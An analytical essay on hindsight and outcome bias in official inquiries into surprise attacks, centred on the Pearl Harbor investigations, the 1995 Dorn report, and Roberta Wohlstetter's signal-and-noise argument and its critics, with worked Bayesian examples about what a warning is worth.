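# Hindsight in Inquiries into Surprise Attacks, from Pearl Harbor to 9/11 and After

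## What an inquiry into a surprise has to judge

Governments that suffer a surprise attack usually hold an official inquiry, or post-mortem, into why nobody stopped it. The United States held several after Pearl Harbor in 1941 and more after September 11, 2001. Israel held one after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and Israeli bodies have investigated the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The members of these inquiries review a file of warnings knowing what followed, while the people who first received those warnings had a much larger pile of paper and did not know what was coming.

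Critics have complained about hindsight in these inquiries since at least 1962, when Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the warnings of the Pearl Harbor attack looked clear only afterwards. The dispute is over what people could have known at the time and what only the outcome revealed. Investigators of industrial accidents and, more recently, of incidents involving AI systems face the same problem.

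### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, each with four possible endings. He told some of them, often falsely, which ending had happened. In all 24 comparisons, students who had heard an ending rated it more likely than students who had heard none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The gap was still 9.2 points when he asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending.

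In a less famous part of the experiment, Fischhoff also asked students how relevant each fact in the account had been to the result. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students who had heard no ending and 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. So knowing the outcome changes which papers in the file look important to investigators, even before they ask what the original readers should have concluded from them.

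The strength of hindsight bias is less settled than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and a standardised effect of 0.60. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled every comparison. The other failure has a nearly identical summary and may rest on the same data. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, describes findings of the bias in many kinds of experimental and real-world settings. The bias is probably real, but no one can give a commission a fixed correction for it.

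Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision's quality by how it turned out. It can occur even when nobody disputes the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions whose risks were stated. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to +3, the decision averaged 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. The risk was the same in both versions, so the raters had no reason to think the death was more foreseeable in one than in the other. The sample was small, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, and FORRT's entry on *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists the replication as successful.

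A commission can overestimate how foreseeable an attack was, and then judge the officials more harshly than even that overestimate would justify.

### Heuer's three claims about intelligence

Richards Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, applied this research to intelligence work. The book collects articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In one chapter, he claims that analysts overrate the accuracy of their past judgments and that readers of intelligence reports underrate how much they learned from those reports. He also claims that overseers, by which he means whoever conducts the post-mortem, judge events to have been more foreseeable than they were.

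Heuer's chapter, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), draws its evidence mostly from students. To support the claim about analysts, he cites a study in which 119 people gave probabilities for possible events on President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972. Three to six months later, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. To support the claim about readers, he cites experiments in which about 320 people answered questions from almanacs. One group saw new questions with the correct answers already marked and had to respond as they would have without the marks. On 19 of 25 questions in one run and 20 of 25 in another, they reported more confidence in the correct answer than they could plausibly have had.

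The evidence for the claim about overseers is Fischhoff's experiment. Heuer overstates the result when he writes that knowing an outcome roughly doubles its perceived probability. On average, the odds (the chance that a thing happens, divided by the chance that it does not) roughly doubled, and the probability rose by less. The probabilities of the four possible endings add up to 100%, so the average started at 25%, and a rise of 10.8 points takes it to about 36%. That distortion is real, but it is too small to make an unforeseeable event look obvious. If commissions find failures obvious, there is probably another cause too, and the arithmetic of warnings (below) is a good candidate.

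Heuer tried one of these experiments on CIA analysts. He asked several who had once made numerical forecasts to recall what they had said. He admits that conditions were far from ideal and the results were not clear-cut, though they tended in the same direction as those of the other experiments. He still expected professionals to show more bias than students, because professionals' careers depend on having been right.

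### Three verdicts in one phrase

The phrase "they should have known" can carry three different verdicts, and each of them needs its own evidence.

When an inquiry says there was a warning, it may mean only that the information existed. This is largely a matter of record, because a cable has a date, a recipient and a time of translation. Hindsight does little harm here, except that it influences which cables the investigators pull. But the finding proves little by itself, because the person who had to decide may never have seen the information.

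An inquiry may find that a competent person should have concluded that an attack was coming. To show this, investigators need everything else that person had to read that week, including the reports that pointed the other way. They also need a standard of competence that isn't based on the outcome. Hindsight bias distorts this finding most, because it affects both the probability investigators assign to the attack and the weight they give each report.

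Or it may mean that the organisation should have been prepared whether or not it expected an attack. A garrison commander who thinks an attack unlikely can still man the guns at dawn, if that takes little effort. Near the end of his paper, Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's advice that plans have to work without certainty. A commission can be very harsh about preparedness without claiming that anyone could have predicted the attack. It still has to watch for outcome bias, because after the attack everyone can see the one precaution that would have helped, and people forget the many equally sensible precautions against attacks that never came.

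Investigators can often prove easily that information existed, but incompetence is hard to prove. They are tempted to show only that the information existed and then write as though they had proved incompetence.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change in an enemy's radio call signs precedes 80% of attacks but also appears in 10% of quiet weeks, and that attacks come in one week in 500. If the call signs change this week, how likely is an attack?

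Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(attack | sign) = (0.80 × 0.002) / (0.80 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.998) ≈ 0.016

That is about 1.6%. Counting weeks makes it easier to see why. Over 5,000 weeks, these rates would produce the following:

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks before an attack | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Quiet weeks | 499 | 4,491 | 4,990 |
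| All weeks | 507 | 4,493 | 5,000 |

The sign appears 507 times, and an attack follows 8 of them. It is still a good sign, because it appears in 80% of the cases where an attack follows and only 10% of the cases where none does. That ratio of eight to one is its diagnostic value. Seeing the sign raises the chance of an attack from 0.2% to 1.6%, which is still low because the base rate of attacks is so low. An inquiry that starts from an attack sees only the 80%, which makes the sign seem impossible to miss.

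None of this clears the people who missed it, because the chance of an attack can be much higher in other conditions. In a crisis, when an attack might come in one week in 20, the same sign raises the chance to about 30%. In the original quiet conditions, two such signs raise it to about 11% and three to about 51%, if the signs are independent. Three reports that trace back to one informant are closer to one sign than to three. Before it blames or clears an agency, a commission that finds several warnings has to ask how common each was in quiet times, whether they came from separate sources, and how tense the period already was.

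The decision to prepare depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the chance of an attack. A 1.6% chance is a poor basis for predicting an attack, but it may be an excellent reason to act, because a precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking if the loss is more than about 63 times the precaution's cost. But acting on every sign would mean 499 false alarms for 8 attacks caught, and an organisation can reduce those false alarms only by accepting more missed attacks.

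An inquiry leaves out the 499 quiet weeks in the table that showed the sign. Studying only the cases that ended in failure is called selecting on the outcome, and it is almost built into how inquiries work. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions to examine policies that turned out well. An inquiry can correct for this by pulling the files for comparable quiet periods and counting how often the same sign appeared, though the work is tedious.

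### Wrong estimates and lucky ones

Inquiries spend much of their time on estimates, the formal written judgments in which intelligence agencies set out what is true or likely. In the US the main kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Abbot Smith, himself a writer of NIEs, describes trying to work out how often they were right and finding that it could not be done. He would have had to check at least 25,000 separate judgments. Most were too easy to deserve credit, and many of the rest could not be clearly scored as right or wrong.

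Smith treats an estimate that something will "probably" happen as a chance of about 60%. Even if the estimators are perfectly calibrated, such events will fail to happen about four times in ten. An estimate can also look like a false alarm when it was as useful as a forecast can be, because the government read it, acted on it and so prevented the event.

Smith's own examples show that an estimate's accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the reasoning behind it, so judging analysts by results would penalize some who reasoned well and reward some who were lucky. American agencies badly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have around 1961. They had almost no hard information beyond a successful Soviet test in 1957, so they relied largely on what the best American missile experts thought a country could build after such a test, which was a defensible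 method. Smith also concedes that the very few projections of Soviet weapons that proved exactly right did so "thanks more to luck than wisdom".

In Smith's experience, senior readers judge the whole output by two or three estimates that affected them directly, and they mostly remember the failures. Smith says his article is a defence of his own office, but the same selection of failures determines what commissions investigate.

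### Hindsight as an excuse

The opposite danger is that officials can dismiss any criticism as "hindsight", even criticism of real negligence, because every failure looks clearer afterwards. An agency under investigation also has an obvious interest in arguing that hindsight biases its critics. Heuer first published his chapter in the CIA's journal in 1978, and Jack Davis, in the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, likewise warns that critics exaggerate how well they would have done and understate the analysts' difficulties. Both men may be right, and Heuer is hard on analysts too.

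The psychologists who study these biases accept that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. Fischhoff allows that a person who has seen several similar campaigns may properly learn from how the latest one ended. Baron and Hershey's raters were wrong to judge the decision by its outcome because they already had all the information the physician had. Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to start by suspecting that a bad result came from a bad decision when the decision maker knew things the judge does not, especially if he has a motive to conceal them. A commission is often in that position when the agency it is investigating controls its own records.

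Telling commissioners to beware of hindsight is not enough, since Heuer reports that warnings about the bias do little or nothing, as does Fischhoff's 2025 review. Heuer suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same file. If so, the file was ambiguous and it is unfair to blame the analysts for misreading it, but if not, hindsight is a poor defence. The people answering still know what happened, so evidence that predates the attack is safer than their imagination, such as a written dissent that a superior ignored, a numerical forecast, or a standing order that a unit did not follow. An officer who skips a required patrol, for example, is negligent whether or not an attack follows.

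## The Pearl Harbor inquiries, 1941 to 1946

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and the airfields around it, killing 2,403 Americans and sinking or damaging eight battleships. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces in Hawaii, whose job was to protect the fleet in harbour. *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995) counted nine official investigations by 1946. Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense, reviewed their evidence half a century later.

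### How the blame moved

Navy Secretary Frank Knox flew to Hawaii the day after the attack and reported within a week. In the U.S. Navy's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, he attributed the Japanese success to a lack of readiness for an air attack, and wrote that both commanders agreed. He added, in a passage Dorn quotes, that neither commander had known what Washington had learned by intercepting Japanese diplomatic messages. This codebreaking, which the Americans called Magic, was one of their most valuable secrets.

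The five-member Roberts Commission (1942), led by Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, heard 127 witnesses in about five weeks. It concluded that the responsible cabinet secretaries and the two service chiefs, General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, had fulfilled their obligations. It charged Kimmel and Short with "dereliction of duty" for failing to confer about the warnings they had received. According to a summary by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, the commissioners discussed Magic but did not cover who received it or what the reports contained. They wrote that investigators in Hawaii had been unable to read the Japanese consul's traffic with Tokyo, which might have been valuable. The public could not know that the Army in Washington had translated an important piece of that traffic in October 1941.

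Kimmel's lawyer lobbied for a fuller hearing, and in 1944 Congress ordered the Army and the Navy to investigate again. A Navy court found no one in the naval service seriously to blame. Admiral Ernest King, who had replaced Stark, disagreed and wrote that both Stark and Kimmel had lacked the judgment their posts required. An Army board criticised Marshall and the Secretary of State as well as Short. The government released the reports only after Japan's defeat. According to the revisionist history *Pearl Harbor*, the government held back 52 pages of the Army report for another two and a half months. Kimmel's lawyer had already announced that the Navy had cleared his client, but Time, in *Pearl Harbor Report*, judged that the new material put both commanders in a worse light.

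The last inquiry was the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946). Its record runs to 39 volumes and includes the text of the earlier investigations. The majority held that the Hawaiian commanders had failed to act on the warnings they received, share intelligence or use the reconnaissance they had. It called these failures "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty", and also criticised Washington for keeping critical information from the commanders. Senators Homer Ferguson and Owen Brewster signed a minority report that put more of the blame on civilian and military leaders in Washington. Dorn quotes the minority as still agreeing that the Hawaiian command deserved criticism for concluding that Hawaii was not in danger.

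Over four years, the charge against the two commanders softened and blame spread to their superiors. This was probably because the later inquiries could set out who had read the intercepts, which the public could not have learned from the 1942 report. Greater care about hindsight probably had little to do with it.

### Who had which message

The table follows Dorn's reconstruction of what each party knew before the attack.

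| Item | When Washington had it | Kimmel | Short | Place it pointed to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bomb plot" message | 9 October | No | No | Pearl Harbor |
| "Winds" code | 26–28 November | Yes | No | None |
| War warnings | Sent 27 November | Yes | Yes | Philippines, Kra Peninsula or Borneo (Kimmel's version) |
| Change of Japanese naval call signs | 1 December | Yes | No | None |
| Four carriers silent on the radio | 2 December | Yes | No | None |
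| Japanese consulates burning codes | 3 December | Yes | Yes, by 6 December | None |
| "Pilot" and fourteen-part messages | 6–7 December | No | No | None |
| "One o'clock" message | 7 December | No | No | None |

In the "bomb plot" message, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, the areas looked like a grid for bombers, but nobody in Washington had sent the message to Hawaii.

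The war warnings contained orders as well as information. Stark told Kimmel to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days, probably by sea against South-East Asia or the Philippines, and to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment". Marshall told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. He ordered Short to carry out reconnaissance and take any other measures Short thought necessary, without alarming civilians, and to report what he had done.

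Kimmel then learned that the Japanese navy, which usually changed its call signs every six months, had changed them for the second time in a month. He also learned that American listeners had picked up nothing from four carriers for 15 to 25 days. He assumed the carriers were in home waters and did not tell Short. He also did not think the code burning was vitally important. The Joint Committee held that, after the war warning, the code burning "very definitely meant war", and soon. That is a fair inference from the information Kimmel had, but it concerns when war would start and does not indicate where the first attack would come.

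The longest argument was over the "winds" code, and it produced little. Tokyo had arranged to include a false weather phrase in its news broadcasts in an emergency, and "East wind, rain" meant war with the United States. A naval officer, Captain Safford, testified that the Navy Department had received this phrase on 4 December. The committee decided that no genuine winds message had arrived before the attack. It added that Washington would have learned nothing new from one about how bad relations with Japan were.

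On 6 December Japan alerted its ambassadors, in the "pilot" message, that a long reply to the American government was coming. The US Navy had thirteen of the reply's fourteen parts that day and the last by about 8 a.m. on the 7th. The reply ended the negotiations but didn't mention an attack. In a separate message, Japan told the ambassadors to deliver it at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Honolulu. Marshall was certain that something would happen at that hour, but nobody in Washington knew what or where.

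Marshall sent a last warning to the Pacific commanders at about noon, and it reached Hawaii after the attack. The Roberts Commission blamed the delay on conditions beyond anyone's control, while Dorn thought officials had been "neither energetic nor effective". Dorn's criticism does not depend on officials having known the target, because if something was going to happen at one o'clock, every American base in the Pacific needed to hear about it quickly. The commission also argued that even if the message had arrived at about 7 a.m., as intended, it would have been too late to help much, because the commanders had taken no measures beforehand. That seems too strong, since guns on the ships were firing within about five minutes of the first bombs, and their crews could have done a good deal to prepare in most of an hour.

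### Where knowing the target changed the reading

Dorn writes that these messages, read together with the "clarity of hindsight", point strongly to an attack on Pearl Harbor at dawn on the 7th, but he doubts that anyone in 1941 read them together. Only the bomb plot message concerned Pearl Harbor, and Dorn thinks that before the attack it might have strengthened the suspicion of sabotage instead. Many other intercepts dealt with consular spying on American ships and bases. To judge the message's value as a warning in October, an investigator would have to ask whether Tokyo had requested a similar grid of other harbours. If it had not, the message was a much better sign of an attack than a routine request for ship movements.

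Dorn's own chronology shows hindsight. He writes that the last group of messages pointed "by the evening of December 6th" to war at dawn the next day. But the hour came from the "one o'clock" message, which his table dates to the 7th. This small error makes the warning seem to have come half a day earlier than it did.

The Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period* (1944), a chapter of the board's findings, contains a more consequential confusion. In March 1941 Rear Admiral Bellinger and General Martin, who commanded Hawaii's patrol planes and Army aircraft, had prepared an estimate for the islands' defence that ranked air attack first among the threats. The board set this against the two men's later testimony that they had not expected a raid, as if the two statements conflicted. But an officer can believe that an attack on Hawaii would most likely come by air and still think any attack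 unlikely. The March estimate is good evidence that Hawaii needed a plan for air defence, but weak evidence that anyone should have expected to use it in the first week of December.

The Roberts Commission knew how the raid had happened, and it read the vague orders of 27 November as requiring the measures that would have met it. It concluded that if the commanders had complied, the radar and the air patrols would have been operating, the anti-aircraft guns would have had crews and ammunition, and aircraft would have been ready to fly. The orders mention none of these measures except reconnaissance. Rear Admiral Turner, who drafted Kimmel's order, expected the fleet to leave harbour. Kimmel kept it in port, and Dorn calls his reading of the order "not unreasonable". The Joint Committee applied an even looser standard, faulting the commanders for lacking a state of readiness designed to meet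 "all possible attacks". No garrison can prepare for every possible attack, and only the outcome shows which one it should have prepared for.

The other reports of those weeks mostly pointed away from Hawaii. On 30 November Stark passed on signs of an imminent attack on the Kra Isthmus, between Burma and Malaya. The next day naval intelligence described Japanese forces gathering to the south, with most of the heavy ships still in home waters. Amy Zegart said in a talk for the Hoover Institution that there had also been several false alarms about Pearl Harbor. Roberta Wohlstetter later drew on the committee's volumes for her argument about noise.

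Still, the commission's emphasis on air defence wasn't pure hindsight. In January 1941 Knox had written that a war could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. He listed bombing from the air as the first danger, followed by torpedoes from the air and then sabotage. Both commanders received copies. In his own standing order that October, Kimmel assumed that a surprise attack on ships in the harbour might come before any declaration of war. These papers support a charge of poor preparation far better than a charge of failing to recognise the warning signs.

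### Faults that were visible beforehand

Roberts's harshest finding, the dereliction charge, depends less on hindsight than the milder findings that replaced it. Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed the Army was running its radar fully. Both were wrong, and neither checked with the other, although they met on 27 November and on 1, 2 and 3 December to discuss garrisons for Wake and Midway islands. Asking at any of those meetings would have exposed both gaps, regardless of where the Japanese fleet was going.

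Conferring might not have saved the fleet. At one of the meetings Kimmel asked his war plans officer about the chance of a surprise air attack, and the officer told him there was none. If both commanders shared that belief, they might have conferred and changed nothing. The finding shows that they neglected a duty, but the commission did not give enough evidence that this neglect was why the defences were down.

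Short's choice of alert can also be criticized on the facts he had. His command had three alert levels, and he ordered the lowest, which covered only sabotage and uprisings "with no threat from without", on the same day Marshall told him that hostile action was possible at any moment. The alert also required him to bunch his aircraft together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

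But Short had told Washington that he was on alert against sabotage. His report said nothing about reconnaissance, which Marshall had ordered, and nobody in the War Department noticed. He then received a second message about sabotage, answered it in detail and took the lack of a reply as approval. The commission accepted that this tended to mislead him, but still concluded that Marshall had fulfilled his command responsibility by issuing the order. The War Department could have checked Short's report against that order without knowing anything about Japanese plans, and an inquiry that blamed Short for not asking questions could have blamed his superiors on the same ground.

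The two warnings on the morning of the attack look the most damning. In one, the USS *Antares* sighted a suspicious object at 6:30 a.m. in the prohibited area off the harbour. A patrol plane and the destroyer USS *Ward* sank the object, a small submarine, within 15 minutes. The *Ward*'s report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12, and he told his chief of staff. The Navy sent another destroyer to investigate, but nobody issued an alert before the raid began at 7:55.

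The Roberts Commission recorded this without saying what the officers should have inferred. If the report was right, a submarine in those waters was strong evidence of hostile intent, and Kimmel had told his ships to expect submarines. But it did not obviously mean that an air attack was coming. It would help in judging the delay to know how often patrols had mistakenly reported submarines, but the commission gave no figure.

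Short had ordered the radar stations to run from 4 to 7 a.m., but a soldier learning to use the equipment asked to stay on at one of them. At about 7:02 he saw what looked like a large flight of planes 130 miles away, slightly east of north. At 7:20 he reported it to a lieutenant who was at the information centre to learn the system. The lieutenant knew that American planes might be nearby and assumed these were American. Dorn considers the mistake reasonable for inexperienced men with new equipment, and the commission held that subordinates were not responsible for the state of readiness.

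The better criticism is of how the radar system was organised. Hawaii had enough partly trained people to run the radar around the clock, and the Navy had not yet assigned any officers to the information centre. Short later said that he ran the stations for training "more than any idea that it would be real". Anyone who inspected the system on 6 December could have seen that it would be hard to turn a sighting into a warning.

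Knowing when an attack came makes it easy to forget the burden of staying ready for one. The commanders testified that stronger defences would have curtailed training or nearly stopped it, and the commission agreed that they lacked the people and equipment to stay on a war footing for long. The commission knew that a full alert begun on 27 November would have had to last ten days, but Kimmel and Short had to allow for months. Some measures would still have taken little effort, such as keeping ammunition near the mobile anti-aircraft guns.

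### The Dorn report of 1995

The families of both officers spent decades asking the government to restore the men's higher wartime ranks on the retired list. Dorn reviewed the question after Senator Strom Thurmond asked the Defense Department to reexamine it. He mostly re-judged old evidence, since he found that nothing discovered after 1946 had radically changed the facts in the committee's volumes. He also found no evidence for theories that officials in Washington had conspired to let the attack happen.

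Dorn concluded that responsibility "should be broadly shared", but that the two commanders had made errors of judgment. He thought the United States probably could not have prevented the attack, and that the failure lay in how lopsided the losses were, since Japan lost only 29 aircraft and six submarines. He supported this judgment about preparation by listing what the commanders had between them: 49 serviceable long-range patrol planes, six heavy bombers fit for reconnaissance, nearly a hundred modern fighters, and cruisers and destroyers that could have served as lookouts.

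Kimmel had argued that he lacked the planes to search in every direction for a sustained period. Dorn replies, correctly, that Kimmel could have ordered a partial search, but such a search could have found the carriers only if it covered the right sector. The carriers came from the north, while the intelligence pointed to the west and south, where most of that morning's scouting took place. Dorn concedes that the carriers might have gone undetected even with different choices.

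He also too readily lists precautions that would have helped against this particular raid, such as torpedo nets inside the harbour. Stark wrote to Kimmel in June 1941 that torpedo planes might need 75 feet of water, and Pearl Harbor was only 30 to 40 feet deep. In the same letter, Stark warned that newer torpedoes ran well in shallower water and that no ship at anchor was safe. Kimmel therefore had reason to ask for nets, but also to think they would be of limited use. Japan had fitted its torpedoes with side vanes so that they would run in shallow water, but this became known only after the attack.

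Part of Dorn's case doesn't depend on foresight. He writes that a captain is accountable when the ship runs aground, whether or not he was on the bridge. By that rule, the defeat alone justified replacing Kimmel and Short. Dorn needs other evidence to show that they judged badly, and for this he relies on the unasked questions, the low alert and the idle radar.

Dorn recommended against restoring Kimmel's and Short's ranks. Kimmel's son told The Spokesman-Review that the government had finally admitted it "didn't send the proper messages to Pearl Harbor". In 1999 the Senate voted to call on the President to advance both men, over the Pentagon's objections. One supporter of the vote quoted Dorn's sentence about shared responsibility as a reason to advance them (Congressional Record, 1999).

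## Signals and noise: Roberta Wohlstetter's critique and its critics

Roberta Wohlstetter based *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) mostly on the Joint Committee's 39 volumes. She worked at RAND, a defence research organisation, and began the study in the mid-1950s. As History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002) explains, she wanted to learn from 1941 how likely a surprise nuclear attack on the United States was to succeed. The Pentagon at first classified the study, and according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) she could not read her own research until it relented.

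Wohlstetter's main terms, signal and noise, come from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. The New York Review of Books credits her with first applying the theory to intelligence at Pearl Harbor. A signal is a piece of information that points to the event that later happened. Noise is all the other information, which is irrelevant to that event, misleads about it, or points somewhere else.

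### The argument of 1962

Wohlstetter opens her last chapter by claiming that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy, and that it failed "not for want of the relevant materials". She then qualifies this heavily. No person or agency ever held all the signals at once. Only a few people saw the Magic intercepts, and only briefly. They had no time to review the messages as a set, and each assumed the other readers had drawn the same conclusions, as L. B. Kirkpatrick relates in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*.

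Someone with all the signals would still have struggled, because many of them had another plausible reading. Wohlstetter wrote that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". She found plenty of evidence in the last days to support every wrong interpretation, and these looked wrong only afterwards.

Much of the other evidence pointed away from Hawaii. Washington warned its Pacific commanders several times about a Japanese move north into Soviet Siberia. Other warnings concerned the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal, according to History News Network. Officials in Washington also had a vast number of reports about the war in Europe to read. Japan did attack the Dutch East Indies and the Philippines, so warnings about them were noise only to someone trying to predict an attack on Hawaii. The warnings about Siberia and Panama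 were wrong, but nothing in November 1941 showed that those were the ones to discard.

There had also been three earlier alerts, the last on 16 October 1941, and Wohlstetter thought these false alarms had dulled attention. Some of that dulling is reasonable, because a commander who has seen the same sign several times without an attack following has learned something about how often it misleads. It becomes a fault when he also stops noticing new signs.

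Finally, people notice the signals that fit what they already expect, and Wohlstetter added that they tend to predict what they want to happen. According to *Roberta Wohlstetter*, a tribute in History News Network, American planners could hardly believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning. They judged Japan's prospects correctly but wrongly concluded that it would not attack. As Wirtz (2024) explains in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, Handel, a scholar of surprise attacks, later described this as a paradox. The riskier an attack looks, the less seriously the victim takes warnings of it, which makes the attack less risky.

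Japan made all of this worse by hiding its preparations and running an elaborate deception programme. It did not settle on the attack until the last minute.

Wohlstetter concluded that governments have to live with uncertainty. She also thought that the advantage had shifted further towards the attacker since 1941, despite much greater spending on intelligence. Kirkpatrick, a CIA officer, admired the book but resisted these conclusions, arguing that postwar reforms had substantially eliminated many of the weaknesses she described. He was right that in 1941 the United States had no agency able to combine all the reports into one estimate, and that it later built one. But combining reports only deals with scattered signals. It does not make an ambiguous message clearer, and it can spread one mistaken expectation through the whole government.

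### Negligence, conspiracy and a poverty of expectations

When Wohlstetter's book appeared, people were still arguing over whether the commanders had been criminally negligent or President Roosevelt had let the attack happen. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword, told the Los Angeles Times that she had "deflated a lot of the controversy about whose fault it was" (*Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*).

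Wohlstetter's evidence is strongest against the conspiracy theory. A plotter would have had to know the target, but none of the last-minute estimates of Japan's objectives included Pearl Harbor, although they listed British and Dutch targets accurately. Anyone who believes in the plot must therefore assume a secret source that left no trace in 39 volumes of testimony and documents.

Wohlstetter could answer the charge of negligence by pointing out that the same failure occurred in many offices at once, among people who each saw only part of the evidence. Replacing one careless officer with a better one would probably have changed little. This is a good defence for people accused of failing to foresee the target, but it does not cover faults such as Short's choice of the lowest alert, which did not depend on picking out the right signals. Not everyone has read her book as an acquittal. The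 New York Review of Books counts her among the historians who hold the two commanders at fault.

Schelling's foreword leaves more room for blame than his later remark suggests. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a passage in which Schelling's causes of surprise include dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, procrastination, decisions that internal disagreement drags out, and people who cannot act until they are sure, "which is usually too late". An inquiry can reasonably fault an organisation for most of these.

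His best-known phrase is "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant an obsession with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. He thought planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A danger they have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it.

This fits Pearl Harbor only in part. Knox and Kimmel had both written in 1941 about a surprise attack on the fleet in harbour, so the Navy had imagined the danger. By December its officers no longer treated such an attack as something that might happen that week, which is a different failure from not imagining it, and probably a more common one.

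### Whether any signal named the target

The historian David Kahn (1991) argued in *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor* that the intercepts contained no real signal that Pearl Harbor was the target, so the failure lay in collecting intelligence rather than analyzing it.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that in early November an analyst puts the chance of war with Japan within weeks at 20%, and the chance that such a war would open with a raid on Hawaii at 5%. The chance of a raid is then 1%. Over the next month, the diplomatic intercepts and the burning of codes raise the chance of war to 90%. But Japan would burn its codes wherever it meant to strike, so the 5% does not change, and the chance of a raid rises only to 4.5%.

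Now add a single report that is four times as likely to turn up if Hawaii is a target as if it is not:

P(raid | report) = (4 × 0.045) / (4 × 0.045 + 0.955) ≈ 0.16

The chance of a raid more than triples, to about 16%. In Kahn's view, Washington had plenty of reports that war was coming but none that gave much indication of where Japan would attack. The best candidate for such a report is the "bomb plot" message, in which Tokyo asked about the ships in Pearl Harbor, provided that it was not asking the same about other harbours.

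Kahn's objection weakens Wohlstetter's most quoted claim, that the Americans failed because of "a plethora of irrelevant" signals and not for lack of relevant ones. If nothing in the file distinguished Hawaii from the other targets, removing the noise would not have revealed that Hawaii was the target. The objection weakens the rest of her argument much less, because she herself wrote that officials lacked a complete list of targets and did not know the date or hour of the attack. This missing information is most of what Kahn thought they should have collected.

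He may also have set too high a standard. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a more elaborate version of this arithmetic to 1941. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. Kimmel had taken the carriers' silence to mean that they were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell also argue that a running calculation might have helped decision makers because the consequences of an attack were so large, even though the probability of each possible attack stayed fairly low. But they built their model knowing where the carriers were going. How informative the silence was in 1941 depends on how often the carriers had gone quiet before and where they had been at the time.

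### Midway and the problem of sorting

Six months later, the same navy's codebreakers in Hawaii, led by Joseph Rochefort, foresaw a major Japanese attack on Midway Island. They had spent months breaking into a Japanese naval code called JN-25, and in the battle that followed American planes sank four Japanese carriers, according to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The Americans had not been able to read these naval messages before December 1941, which supports Kahn. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* centres on Rochefort's need to persuade Admiral Chester Nimitz, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, to trust his analysis.

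The most serious objection to Wohlstetter's argument comes from Ariel Levite (1987), who compared the two cases in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise* and charged that her sorting of reports into signals and noise itself relies on hindsight. She calls an item a signal because it turned out to point to the attack, and no analyst in 1941 could have sorted the reports that way. The sorting even shapes her table of contents, which begins with chapters called "Signals for Honolulu" and "Noise in Honolulu".

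If a signal is any information that later proved relevant, almost any attack will have had signals. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes it as a general proposition that accurate signals will always be in the intelligence pipeline before a significant failure. Finding signals afterwards therefore proves very little, because an inquiry may find them after any attack.

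Levite's charge undermines Wohlstetter's claim that the material was sufficient, but not her account of ambiguity. It may even strengthen that account, since the people who read the reports had no labels separating signals from noise. The remedy is to measure the diagnostic value of each kind of report, using files from quiet periods as well. A later statistical test on diplomatic cables, described below with the Iranian revolution, is one attempt at this.

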